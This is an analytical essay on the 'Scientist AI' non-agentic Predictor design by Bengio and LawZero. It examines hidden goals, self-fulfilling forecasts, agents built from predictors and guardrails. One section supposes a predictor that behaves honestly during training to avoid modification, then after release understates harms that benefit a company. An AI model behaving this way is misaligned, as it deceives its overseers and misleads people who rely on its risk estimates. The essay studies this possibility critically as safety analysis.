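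LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, larger agents that people might build on top of the Predictor, groups of interacting Predictors, or priors and datasets designed to produce harmful answers.

LawZero also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This can be true only of dangers that come from the Predictor's own hidden goals. In the toxin example, a more accurate answer would be more useful to a poisoner.

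### Could an accurate predictor contain an agent?

Rewarding only accurate predictions might not prevent a Predictor from developing goals. Suppose a network contains a process whose goal is to make a certain company rich. The process answers every training question honestly, because training would change it if it answered wrongly, but after release it underestimates any harm that would benefit the company. If no training question reveals the difference, the network scores as well as an honest one.

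In the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter objects that the argument assumes an agent already exists and has been trapped in a box, whereas people make predictors by fitting models to past observations. The reply is that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses its outputs based on their results. On this view, consequentialists can handle more kinds of problems than a collection of rules of thumb can.

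The objection and the reply are both partly right. Developers don't need to start with an agent, but they could still end up with one. But general ability doesn't obviously require goals about the world. A predictor may need to search through many explanations, yet it can choose the one that best fits the data without preferring one future to another.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor with a harmful hidden goal would have to depart from the posterior in a coordinated way. Such departures would be rare, and training would never reward them. The Explainer also has to put the reasons for an answer into words, so a false explanation would tend to conflict with the Predictor's other answers. And because the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, a long deception would be harder to sustain. They concede that an internal process could still have beliefs that it never puts into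 words.

Their objective has only one minimum, which specifies the Predictor's answers but not how it arrives at them. A network with goals would also score a perfect zero if it always gave the posterior's answers. The safety theorem defines danger by the effects of the answers, which is reasonable for a safety argument, but it means that even a very small probability of danger wouldn't establish that the Predictor has no preferences.

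### Ignoring its own influence

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the system could make predictions about an imaginary world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. This would remove any reason to make a forecast come true, but could also make forecasts less accurate. If the candidate's supporters stay home when they expect her to win, a system that ignored its influence would forecast her original chance of 0.8, which would be wrong as soon as anyone published it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* says that the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself is philosophically difficult.

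The 2026 design handles this objection better. The Predictor answers questions such as "How likely is she to win if you announce 0.7?", and the surrounding program looks for a probability that would still be accurate once announced. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

Several announcements may match their own effects, as 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 did in the bank example. Bengio and colleagues let the program use a published rule to pick the safest one, here 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues mention choosing without regard to the consequences, for instance by picking the least committal forecast about the future. If that means the forecast closest to 0.5, the program would announce 0.6, making a run six times as likely as if it had announced 0.1. Even a rule that ignores consequences affects what happens, so it seems better for people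 to consider the consequences when they choose the rule.

### Turning predictions into actions

Users can build an agent out of a Predictor with very little code. A salesman could write a program that composes a thousand emails, has the Predictor estimate how likely each is to persuade a customer, and sends the best one. The Predictor has no preference between the emails, but the combined system acts as if it wanted the sale. If the salesman gave the program a more dangerous aim, the Predictor's accuracy would make the system more dangerous.

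Bengio and colleagues accept that a system may be agentic even if its Predictor isn't. They want any agency to be in code that people can inspect, and they want the guardrail to check what it does. Fornasiere and colleagues would also bar the public from asking how agents behave, so that nobody could learn to make a drug by asking what an expert chemist would do. These restrictions depend on the operator, and someone who stole the Predictor could remove them.

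*Some Thoughts* argues that the Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. This seems right about systems people build around the Predictor, but the argument doesn't show that the Predictor would have goals of its own. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the design as one layer of protection, which developers should combine with independent verification and operational controls.

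### Does the design show that belief without preference is possible?

The posterior is a mathematical function and has no preferences, but an agent with strong preferences could have exactly the same posterior. So we can't tell from the function what a system that computes it would be like. To show that a capable reasoner doesn't need goals, someone would have to build one and find good evidence that it has none.

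The 2026 paper reports no trained Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues say work on the system is under way and they are testing each component at increasing scales. Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor from random settings instead of starting with an existing language model. They suggest training several Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar values of J. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but as they point out, finding none wouldn't prove it. For now, the design gives reasons to think a capable predictor without goals is possible, but it isn't an example of one.

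Even if the Predictor worked, it would still be unclear whether its numbers were credences. On Hofweber and colleagues' account they could be, but on Elliott's this is as doubtful as it is for the weather program, because nothing in the Predictor could count as a desire. The guardrail does use the Predictor's numbers to make a decision, since it withholds an answer when the estimated added harm is high enough. But the guardrail also contains a list of harms to avoid and a limit on acceptable risk. If the numbers are credences only because they are connected to a decision, they are the credences of the whole system, which does have something like preferences.
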